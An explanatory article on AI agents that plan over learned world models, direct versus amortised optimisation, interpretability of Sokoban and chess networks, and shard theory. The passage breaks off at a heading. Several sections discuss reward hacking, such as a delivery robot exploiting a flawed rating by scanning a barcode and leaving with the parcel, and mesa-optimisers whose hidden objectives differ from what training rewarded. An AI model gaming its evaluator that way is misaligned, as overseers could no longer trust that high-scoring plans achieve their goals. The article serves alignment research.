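# Planning over a learned world model, and whether an AI agent must be aligned to evaluations of its plans

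## World models, plans and scores

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and acts. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that operate a computer are all agents. An agent can choose its actions by predicting the outcomes of several plans, scoring those outcomes and following the plan that scores best. It can also act from learned habits and preferences, as a practised driver brakes at a red light without comparing alternatives. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, disagree about how dangerous it is to choose plans by imperfect scores. They also disagree about whether an agent that chooses by scores must end up caring about the scores.

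### A robot with four moves

Take a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. The floor is a grid, and at each step the robot can move north, south, east or west. Its state is everything about the situation that bears on the next move: where the robot stands, which room the parcel is for, which doors are open. Its policy is the mapping from states to moves, which researchers write as

$$a = \pi(s)$$

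where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $\pi$ the policy. If the robot goes east whenever it leaves the lift with a parcel for room 12, that is part of its policy. Every agent has a policy in this wide sense, because every agent does something in each situation. Agents differ in how they arrive at the move. A robot with a learned policy feeds the state into a neural network and gets a move out in one pass, with no comparison of routes.

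The designers also need to score outcomes, which they do with a reward function. Suppose it gives 20 points when the parcel reaches its room and subtracts 1 point for each move the delivery takes. A delivery in six moves earns 14 points, and one in ten moves earns 10. Researchers commonly treat such problems as Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, starts from this formalism.

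The robot does not know those probabilities at first. A world model is the part of an agent that estimates them, or more loosely the part that predicts what will follow from an action. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun, a computer scientist, defined it similarly in an April 2026 lecture, as a system that takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. LeCun added that an agent can use such a system for planning. The robot can plan a route by chaining predictions. It imagines going east, gets a predicted state, then imagines going north from there, and so works out where the whole route would end while still standing in the lift.

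*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls the term "world model" overloaded and notes that some networks other researchers call world models need not contain one under the paper's definition.

A sequence of imagined moves is a plan. With four moves to choose from, there are 4 plans of one step, 16 of two steps, and $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 of ten steps. Twenty steps give about 1.1 trillion. A robot that plans ten steps ahead follows the rule

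$$(a_1^*, \ldots, a_{10}^*) = \underset{a_1, \ldots, a_{10}}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{p}}\left[\, r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_{10} \,\right]$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_{10}$ are the rewards for the ten moves, $\hat{p}$ is the learned world model, and $\mathbb{E}_{\hat{p}}$ is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The arg max is the sequence of moves with the largest average, so the robot chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward under its learned model.

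For example, the short way to room 12 takes six moves and passes through the copy room, whose door is open half the time. If the door is open, the robot earns 14 points. If it is shut, the robot pushes against it until its ten moves run out and loses 10 points. The expected total is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × (−10) = 2. The way round the courtyard has no doors, takes ten moves and always earns 10 points, so the planner chooses it for its higher expected total. Now suppose the robot has only seen the copy room on busy mornings and has learned that the door is always open. The planner then scores the short way at 14 and chooses it, although its true expected total is still 2. The survey *World Models* (2026) identifies this kind of error, model bias, as the characteristic weakness of agents that rely on a world model.

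Practical planners relax this rule in two ways. Many carry out only the first move of the best plan, observe the new state and search again, which is called model-predictive control. They also search fewer moves ahead by using a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. In the robot's building, a spot three clear moves from the right room is worth 17 points. A robot that has learned such values can evaluate only the 64 three-move plans, scoring each by adding the rewards it predicts along the way to the value of the final state.

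An agent chooses between plans by comparing their evaluations, or scores. In the formula, a plan's score is its expected total reward, but it could also be a rating from an office manager who reads the proposed routes, or from a network that has learned from her past ratings. Every score depends on a prediction and on a judgement of what the agent predicts. Either can be wrong, through a false prediction such as the one about the copy-room door, or a false judgement such as a rating network overvaluing routes past the manager's own office.

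### Learning to choose

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that it gets more reward. Model-free methods adjust the policy or the value function directly. After a quick delivery, the algorithm makes the moves that led to it more likely, and after a slow one, less likely. The trained robot then acts without searching through imagined futures. *World Models* describes agents trained with standard model-free algorithms such as PPO in this way. A model-free agent has no separate component built as a world model, but it may still form something like one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* cites a report by Wijmans and colleagues (2023) of map-like representations inside agents that had learned to navigate.

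Model-based methods learn how the world responds to actions and then use that knowledge. The obvious use is to search for a plan when making a decision, as the robot does with its formula. An agent can also use its model for training. *World Models* describes Dreamer, a system that improves its behaviour by practising on imagined sequences of events inside its own model. So an agent can rely heavily on a world model without comparing plans each time it acts. The usual reason for learning a model is to need less real experience, since one real trip down a corridor can inform predictions about many routes that pass through it.

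A planner is also easier to redirect because its parts are separate. If the manager decides that quiet matters more than speed, the designers can give the planning robot a new reward function and leave its world model alone. A learned policy has the old priorities built into it. According to a summary of AI researcher Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive*, a policy that is optimal under one reward function may do very badly under another, but current machine learning still favours such policies because they are much more efficient.

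An agent can learn by imitation without any reward. In behavioural cloning, the designers record a human porter at work and train a network to make the move that the porter made in each state. The same recordings can also train a world model, since each one shows a state, a move and what came next. A policy shouldn't copy a porter who wanders about, but recordings of the wandering are quite good for training a world model because they cover more of the building. According to *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023), an agent that plans directly in a model learned from demonstrations can fall arbitrarily far short of the best behaviour, because the demonstrations may leave out parts of the world where the model is then inaccurate. The survey's simple remedy is to let the agent act in the real environment and correct the model.

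### Where a score can stand

A score can serve as a training signal, as a way to choose between plans, or as an agent's goal. Much of the dispute about planners comes from confusing these roles.

A score used in training changes the agent and is not needed afterward. The model-free robot can deliver parcels for years with no reward function on board. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, emphasizes this in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*. He compares reward to a chisel that shapes how the agent thinks, and he denies that a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) is the kind of thing that could be a goal. In his view, nobody should assume that an agent trained on a reward will pursue that reward.

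The planning robot uses scores for every decision in its search for a plan, comparing up to 1,048,576 of them and following the route with the highest. That alone does not establish what the robot cares about. For example, a driver who picks the route with the earliest estimated arrival wants to get home, and would ignore the estimate if they learned that the navigation system had the wrong address.

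An agent might also want a high score for its own sake. Suppose that the manager's rating network gives top marks to any plan that includes a scan of the parcel's barcode at room 12. One robot wants the parcel to arrive, and consults the ratings because highly rated plans usually achieve this. If its world model predicts that a plan would scan the barcode and then carry the parcel away again, it has a reason to drop the plan whatever its rating. A second robot wants highly rated plans, so it has no reason to drop this one and has a reason to look for others like it. The two robots behave identically on most days, so it is hard to tell from their behavior which one the designers have built.

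Real systems can combine the roles. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, learns from wins and losses how to evaluate a position. When it plays, it uses tree search, which looks ahead through branching moves, and judges the positions it reaches with the learned evaluations. A commenter in the discussion *I was under the impression that PPO was a recently invented algorithm* argues that this does not show that AlphaZero pursues reward, because the trained system might pursue something that went along with reward during training, such as winning or capturing pieces. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* argues instead that tree search does maximise reward directly, while model-free training yields rules of thumb that involve no reasoning about reward. This commenter adds that programs in the style of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, contain both.

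The two comments disagree less than they seem to. A search that follows every line to the end of the game and counts wins uses the reward itself. The commenter who defends AlphaZero accepts that a system that got most of its power from such a search would be a different case. A search that stops early and relies on a learned evaluator uses an estimate, which may be wrong. Neither description shows whether any part of the system would prefer a real win to a position that the evaluator overrates.

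The simplest planner may have no such preference. A robot that consists only of the planning formula takes whichever plan scores best. If the manager's rating network supplies the score, the robot will scan the barcode and leave with the parcel whenever that plan scores highest. Distinguishing between searching with a score and wanting the score requires an agent with more structure, such as something that governs which plans it thinks of and when it distrusts a rating.

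### The exchange between Turner and Millidge

The question took its present form in the comments on Turner's *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*. The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In reply to a passage by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Turner writes that alignment does not require robust grading, by which he means a way of scoring that holds up even against plans designed to fool it. He does want designers to consider how rewards shape a model's later decisions, for example when a language model is rewarded for submitting a proposal for alignment research. More broadly, Turner thinks designers should build an agent that values the outcome itself, rather than one motivated to have its plans score well. The agent would do so through what he calls shards,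 which are learned influences on decisions that become active in particular situations.

Millidge agreed with much of this but disagreed that aligning agents to evaluations of plans is unnecessary. He said that Turner was describing "just direct optimization", which his comment glosses as planning over a world model. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, he explains the term as choosing actions by working out how good particular courses of events would be. He argued that an agent sometimes has no alternative, because it has no behaviour to copy and cannot practise enough by trial and error. It then has no true reward and must optimise against a reward function that it has learned. He was also not sure that such an agent would be hard to align. Go programs work this way and do exactly what their designers want, because the rules of Go supply an exact reward. In other domains,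 he thought the main threat was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it. He compared this to overfitting, a familiar and treatable fault in machine learning.

Turner answered the point about planning in a single line: "FWIW I don't consider myself to be arguing against planning over a world model."

According to that reply, Millidge was defending using a score to search for a plan, and Turner was objecting to making the score the agent's aim. Both can be right if an agent can search hard with a learned score and still care about parcels. But if searching hard enough amounts in practice to wanting the score, Turner's objection applies to the planners that Millidge thinks AI will sometimes need.

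## Direct and amortised optimisation, and networks that learn to plan

When Millidge told Turner that he was describing "just direct optimization", he was distinguishing it from amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out its answer afresh in each situation, as the delivery robot does when it compares routes. An amortised optimiser has learned a mapping from many earlier cases, which gives it an answer without a new search. The term is used by analogy with accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over many years, because the work done in training serves every later use. Millidge expects the two kinds of system to go wrong in different ways. Many real systems combine both methods, and some networks that nobody built as planners have learned to plan.

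### Solving one case or learning from many

The terms come from Bayesian statistics, where the task is to infer something hidden from data. Suppose the delivery robot has a blurry camera image $x$ and must estimate its own position $z$. Bayes' rule fixes how probable each position is given the image. Statisticians call this distribution the posterior, $p(z \mid x)$, and it is usually too hard to compute exactly. In variational inference they choose a simpler distribution $q(z;\theta)$, such as a bell curve whose parameters $\theta$ are its centre and its width, and look for the parameters that bring it closest to the posterior:

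$$\theta^* = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\; \mathrm{KL}\left[\, q(z;\theta) \,\|\, p(z \mid x) \,\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. The robot solves this problem from scratch for each image, usually through many small adjustments. Millidge calls this direct optimisation, and statisticians call it iterative inference.

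The amortised method trains a neural network $f_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, on a dataset $D$ of images that already have their best parameters attached:

$$\phi^* = \underset{\phi}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\theta^*) \sim D}\left[\, L\big(\theta^*, f_\phi(x)\big) \,\right], \qquad \hat{\theta} = f_{\phi^*}(x)$$

$L$ measures how far the network's answer is from the right one. Training adjusts the weights to minimise $L$ across the whole dataset. After that, a new image takes one pass through the network.

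These are slightly corrected versions of the formulas in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. One commenter there objected that Millidge's direct formula compares $q$ with the joint distribution of the data and the hidden quantity instead of the posterior. The same $q$ minimises both, because with the image fixed, the joint distribution is the posterior multiplied by a constant, $p(x)$.

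The amortised method does not strictly need cases whose best parameters are already known. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that adjusts the network's weights until it does well on the original objective, averaged over the dataset. This version suits reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the best actions in advance.

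Amortising makes optimisation faster but somewhat less accurate. The *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* reports that it solves some problems many orders of magnitude faster than traditional optimisation, because a network can learn the structure that similar problems share. Millidge's *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes that the parameters it finds are generally worse than those found by optimising each case directly, and that combining the two methods can improve on either.

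### The same distinction for actions

To apply this to action, Millidge and colleagues treat good behaviour as if it were data. They introduce a variable $\mathcal{O}_t$ that equals 1 when step $t$ was optimal, and they let its probability grow exponentially with reward, as $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a constant called the temperature. The agent then infers which actions would make it likely that every step was optimal. A direct optimiser solves this for the situation at hand:

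$$\underset{\theta}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{q(\tau;\theta)}\left[\log p(\mathcal{O}_{1:T}=1 \mid \tau)\right] + \mathcal{H}\left[q(a_{1:T} \mid s_{1:T};\theta)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions, and the logarithm comes to its total reward divided by $\beta$. $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, which is higher when the agent spreads its probability over more actions. An amortised optimiser maximises the same quantity averaged over a dataset, by adjusting the weights of one network:

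$$\underset{\phi}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(\tau)}\left[\log p(\mathcal{O}_{1:T}=1 \mid \tau)\right] + \mathcal{H}\left[q_\phi(a_{1:T} \mid s_{1:T})\right] \right]$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the reward term dominates the entropy term, so the direct formula reduces to the delivery robot's planning rule and the amortised formula reduces to ordinary model-free training.

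Direct optimisation of actions usually means model-based planning, and amortised optimisation usually means a model-free policy. *Control as Hybrid Inference* (2020) likewise treats several planning algorithms as iterative inference over sequences of actions. But Millidge and colleagues point out that some methods from control theory compute a fresh policy for each state, which makes them direct even though they don't produce a fixed plan. They also describe a network that maps a state straight to a whole sequence of actions, which they compare to the fixed action patterns of animals, though they found no established example of one. A robot controlled by such a network would leave the lift with a ten-move plan without ever having compared it with another, so finding a plan inside an agent does not show that the agent searched for it.

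A commenter on Millidge's post suggested a more familiar example from language models. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They can use it to adjust the language model until it gives good answers at the first attempt, which is amortised optimisation. Or they can leave the language model unchanged, have it write many answers, and keep the one with the highest predicted rating. This is direct optimisation, and it takes much more computation for each question.

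### What Millidge thinks follows

According to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a chess program that uses tree search needs only the rules of the game and computing power. It plays better with more computation, and with unlimited computation it would find the best move. An amortised chess player, by contrast, has to learn from millions of games, and extra computation only helps it fit the pattern in those games more closely. Millidge gives the example of a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. Its training data contain no such book, so a model that fits the data perfectly would write what people today might guess the book says.

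Generalisation differs for the same reason. A planner given more time may find a move unlike anything it has done before, and its past behaviour does not limit how different that move can be. An amortised agent in a new situation extends the patterns it learned, and how well it does so depends on how well its network generalises. Millidge thinks such agents will mostly stay close to their past behaviour, and that researchers may be able to predict how far they will stray. He argues that more computation could make them safer if dangerous behaviour has a low probability in the training data. The remaining danger would be misgeneralisation, where the network gives dangerous behaviour more probability than the data warrant.

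Millidge concludes that the designers of an unboundedly powerful direct optimiser can control only its reward function, so its alignment depends entirely on getting that function right. Designers of an amortised agent can also choose its training data. He thinks shard theory, the account of learned values that Turner helped to develop, describes amortised agents, while Yudkowsky's warnings describe a direct optimiser. He expects the first very capable systems to be mostly amortised with some direct optimisation, though he says he is highly uncertain.

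Commenters on the post doubted the reassuring part of this. One argued that learning a distribution does not make a system benign, since almost any system fits that description. On this view, "choose safe data" restates the alignment problem, because nobody has the dataset that would solve it, one showing exactly how a very capable system should act.

In a reply in the same discussion, someone, apparently Millidge, points out that small errors in a model or an action compound quickly over a long plan, so in practice planners replan after each step. Planning works best when actions are discrete, chance plays a small part, and the planner can tell early that a branch is hopeless. Chess has all of these features, an office building has some, and the world outside has fewer.

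### Hybrid systems

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, used learned networks to make tree search manageable. One network proposed promising moves, and another estimated who was winning. Later versions, starting with AlphaGo Zero, also used the results of the search to train their network. MuZero extended this to games whose rules the program does not know, by searching in a learned world model.

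Consider the delivery robot with such a system. It stands at the lift, and its learned policy gives east a probability of 0.70, north 0.20, and south and west 0.05 each. The search now runs, say, 100 simulated trips. At each state $s$ on a simulated trip it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that tried this move, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability from the learned policy. $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count earlier visits to the state and earlier tries of the move, and $c$ is a constant. At first $P$ dominates, so the search mostly tries east. When a simulated trip reaches a state the search has not examined, the value network estimates how well things will go from there, and the search adds this estimate to the averages along the route. If the eastern trips keep ending at a shut door,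 their average falls and the search shifts to trying north.

After 100 trips, the search may have gone north 64 times, east 30 times, and south and west three times each. The robot goes north. Training then adjusts the policy towards 0.64 for north and 0.30 for east, and adjusts the value network towards what happened. At the next visit to the lift, the search starts with a better guess and can use its trips to make finer distinctions between plans. If the policy leaves only two serious candidates at each step, the search has 1,024 ten-step plans to consider instead of 1,048,576.

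In these systems the learned policy stores the results of earlier searches, so any mistake in the value network can affect the search and then enter the policy. A robot trained this way would still act on habits that an imperfect score had helped to form, even if its search code were later removed. Designers cannot tell from the word "amortised" whether those habits came from a human porter or from a planner that exploited a flaw in the ratings.

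Hybrids can also be looser. Millidge and colleagues suggest using compute-intensive planning only where the learned answer is likely to be poor, and Millidge notes that people seem to do something similar, relying on habit unless a task is new or hard. A commenter on his post imagined a planner that uses a language model to generate a few broad options and searches over those instead of thousands of small movements. Others expected developers to build direct optimisers from programs that call a language model repeatedly.

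### Objections to the distinction

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective. Every mesa-optimiser is a direct optimiser in Millidge's sense, but some direct optimisers, such as AlphaZero's tree search, are not mesa-optimisers. Engineers wrote that search and can read in the code what it maximises. A mesa-optimiser arises inside a network during training, without anyone having written it, so its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives this danger as a reason to study how networks plan. In Millidge's terms, the worry is that amortised training might produce a direct optimiser.

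Millidge thought a single pass through a current network was unlikely to perform powerful direct optimisation. A feed-forward network sends its input through a fixed number of layers without looping, and tree search seems to need looping and branching. He was less confident about language models that write many words in a row, since each word becomes input for the next pass. A commenter on the post replied that nobody knows what architecture direct optimisation requires, and that the range of possible feed-forward networks is very large. The commenter also thought that language models imitate purposeful people too well to have nothing like search inside them. Another commenter disagreed with the last point, because a large enough stock of learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour.

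Millidge's contrast between direct and amortised optimisers under unlimited computation assumes that the amortised agent's dataset stays fixed. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning produces its own data, and a developer with more computing power will mostly use it to generate more experience. A commenter on the post argued that unlimited experience would include whatever dangerous solutions a direct optimiser would have found, and that the agent would learn them. Removing those solutions from the dataset might be as hard as keeping a planner away from them. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that amortised agents stay close to safe behaviour, which holds best for systems that imitate a fixed body of human work. Agents trained by reinforcement learning still have one advantage over direct optimisers, because the search happens before deployment and designers can test the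 resulting policy.

### World models in capable agents

The distinction between direct and amortised optimisation is hard to apply to a network that learns to plan without being given a planner. The weakest evidence of such planning shows only that the network contains a world model. Stronger evidence shows that it also searches, comparing alternative plans before it acts, and the strongest shows that it gives each plan an explicit score. An agent could have a world model without searching, and it could search by crude rules without computing anything like expected reward.

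The most general result is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. The agents in the proof receive a goal and the history so far, and return an action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as collecting a parcel, passing the copy room and reaching room 12, or a choice between such sequences. The depth $n$ of a sequence is its number of sub-goals. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, on every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance.

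The theorem says that anyone who can query such an agent can work out the environment's transition probabilities from its choices alone. If $P$ is the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The copy-room door, for example, is open half the time. For an agent that performs perfectly on goals up to depth 51, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$, so the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to about 0.14. The robot that learned the door is always open therefore cannot be this competent. Relative to an event's probability, the bound is weaker for rare events, so a capable agent may know little about them.

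The proof extracts this information by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the robot must commit, through its first move, to finding the door open at most $k$ times in 50 visits or to finding it open more than $k$ times. A competent robot picks the more likely option. By raising $k$ and noting where the robot switches, an observer learns roughly how often the door is open. Richens and colleagues also showed that an agent competent only at goals one step away can act perfectly without its choices revealing the transition probabilities.

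They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of their situation. The extended theorem also applies to less general agents.

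This result concerns the information an agent contains, and Richens and colleagues state that it does not show that the agent uses its world model to plan. A giant table listing the right move for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem without planning. But the theorem does mean that having a world model can't distinguish the two sides of the dispute. An agent with learned habits and values that can handle long and varied tasks has a world model in this sense, just as an explicit planner does. Whether it searches depends on its internals.

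### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have most closely studied agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for this game called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one moment to the next, and the best-known version performs three rounds of computation through three layers before each move. Its designers trained it without a world model or a search algorithm. They argued that it nevertheless plans, citing as evidence that it generalises well and solves more levels when it gets extra time before moving. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) measured a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps.

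Extra time might help for some reason other than planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, and together their predictions traced connected paths from boxes to targets.

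A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one and checked that the agent normally took the short one. Then they edited the network's activity, adding the pattern that stands for "never" on squares along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they did this at the last layer for the agent's path, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases, against 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. For the path of a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The plans also became more accurate when the agent had to wait, and they emerged in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from waiting.

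That is strong evidence that the agent forms plans that guide its behaviour, but the evidence for search is more qualitative. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the agent builds several plans at a time, extending them forward from boxes and backward from targets. It sometimes drops an obvious route that turns out to be blocked and forms a longer one. Bush and colleagues interpret this as a search that evaluates plans.

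Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), who ran a similar study on harder levels, were more cautious. They reserve the word "search" for generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. Their probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they altered the plan for a box, its movement changed accordingly in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if they counted a success in any direction that did not obviously ruin the level. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push, and that its plans change 60% faster during these circles. But they found no representation of each plan's value, and they could not match the benefit of extra time to the work a standard search algorithm would need. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in their sense. It may instead improve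 a single plan by rules of thumb.

The two groups also got different results from changing the agent's own path, which had the intended effect in only 7.1% of cases on the hard levels, compared with 98.8% for Bush and colleagues. They used different methods, but the levels may explain much of the gap, since Bush and colleagues built theirs so that a single detour would still solve the puzzle. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, suggest another reason, which is that the agent's own path matters only when the agent is not pushing a box, because otherwise the plan for the box determines the move.

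In that later study, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that certain channels of the network's internal state, which they call path channels, each represent movement in one direction. High activity in the "right" channel at a square means that a box there will go right. When the researchers erased what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. To check that the difference was not due to the number of channels, they repeated the test on a random 37 of the path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

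They could also follow how a plan forms. Some weights in the network extend a path by one square in its current direction, and weaker ones make it turn. These weights encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a learned world model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which the same weights carry back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace them. Where two paths conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

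By this account, the DRC agent has part of a world model and a process that does much of what search does. It extends alternative paths, drops those that fail and resolves conflicts between them. The closest thing to a score for each path is the strength of its activity in the network, and nobody has shown that this strength estimates future reward. The training method requires the network to predict future reward for the situation as a whole, but researchers have not found it making such predictions for each competing plan. If that picture is right, an agent can choose between plans without computing an explicit score for each one. Such an agent would have no plan score to pursue, although it could still choose badly.

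### Looking ahead in chess and verse

The DRC agent has a loop, so it does not test Millidge's doubt about feed-forward networks, but a chess network does. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with tree search, but the network alone can propose a move in a single pass. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network on tactical puzzles with one best line of play, where judging a move depends on the moves that come after it. They replaced the network's internal activity at individual squares with activity from another position and measured how much its choice of move changed. The effect was unusually large at squares where later moves of the solution would land. The network was therefore using information about future moves when it chose the present one.

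Jenner and colleagues claim that the network looks ahead, but not that it searches, because they examined a single line of play and did not test whether it compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the same network and found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also gives evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves, and he found that its look-ahead depends heavily on the position. These results make Millidge's architectural argument look too strong, since a fixed number of layers can look several moves ahead, though seven moves is far short of the open-ended search he had in mind. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built on a feed-forward network.

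Something similar happens in language models on a small scale. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and before the model began the second, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line leading to that word. The model had chosen an ending and fitted the earlier words to it. The two candidates hint that the model compared possible endings, but the experiment did not identify a score that decided between them.

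Even where a network looks ahead, the result may not control what it does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether the network's look-ahead breaks down there or still works but is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. These priors are general tendencies, acquired from many games, to favour some moves over others. In those positions the network still computes something about the future, but the priors determine its move.

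## Shards: values as learned influences on decisions

Shard theory holds that an agent's values are learned tendencies, like the chess network's priors, and that some of them use planning. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first developed it as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, describes shards as influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement and activated in particular contexts. According to AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, the approach focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

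Turner uses "value" and "shard" almost interchangeably. If someone values doing well at school, something in their mind favours, in a range of situations, actions and plans that lead to learning, good grades and the respect of classmates. A shard is therefore one part of an agent's policy.

One way to write this down for a neural network treats each shard as adding a number, or bid, to each available action. If $b_i(a,c)$ is the bid of shard $i$ for action $a$ in context $c$, the probability of the action is

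$$\pi(a \mid c) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_i b_i(a,c)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\sum_i b_i(a',c)\right)}$$

Suppose the delivery robot can go east to deliver its parcel or west to its charger. A delivery shard bids 2 for east. A charging shard bids 3 for west when the battery is low and nothing otherwise. The robot goes east with probability 0.88 when the battery is full and 0.27 when it is low. It is an open question whether real networks divide into parts this neatly.

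### How reward forms a shard

Shards form through credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier computations a reward strengthens. In CHAI's example, a person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward centre activates. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After many such events, the person tends to seek out friends in similar situations.

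The simplest way of training an artificial policy by reinforcement has the same form. If the agent takes action $a$ in context $c$ and then receives reward $R$, the algorithm changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)$$

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The reward only scales the change. The network does not need to receive $R$ as an input or represent it internally, so it can get better at obtaining reward without reward becoming one of its goals.

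Pope and Turner's main example is a baby learning to like juice. One of the baby's innate reward circuits responds to sugar. When the baby happens to grab a juice pouch in front of it and drinks, the reward strengthens the tendency to grab and drink juice that it can see. Later the baby has a rough world model, in which juice can be within reach but out of sight. One day it happens to turn around, sees the pouch, and the existing tendency leads it to grab the pouch and drink. This time the reward also strengthens the tendency to turn around when the baby believes there is juice behind it. After many repetitions, the baby's juice-seeking comes to depend on where it thinks the juice is, not only on what it sees.

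The baby next learns a crude form of planning, using rules such as "if the world model predicts that this movement will bring a juice pouch into view, make the movement". These rules are easy to learn because the baby can already predict the effects of its movements. Other shards are growing at the same time. A baby that turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice may get neither, so learning favours a planner that settles on one course. Pope and Turner describe the juice shard as bidding for plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice, and perhaps against plans that will not.

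The baby in this story ends up wanting juice without needing any idea of reward. The same could hold for an AI agent, but that depends partly on what the agent tries during training. In the comments on LawrenceC's summary of shard theory, one defender imagines that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, could earn a million points through a glitch that requires 300 exact actions in a row. An agent that maximised reward would perform them. Training would almost certainly never produce such an agent, because it strengthens only what the agent has done, and the agent would not stumble on that sequence.

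LawrenceC expects a stronger pull towards reward. As developers train an agent on more kinds of tasks, fewer things other than reward correlate with it across all of them. An agent that pursues an imperfect substitute will sometimes earn less reward, and training will select against it. A defender of shard theory in the same discussion did not rule this out, estimating a 2–5% chance that agents end up deciding mainly by something very close to reward and about a 60% chance that they care about reward for its own sake to some degree. By those estimates, a desire for reward is much more likely to be one shard among several than the dominant one.

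### The candy shard

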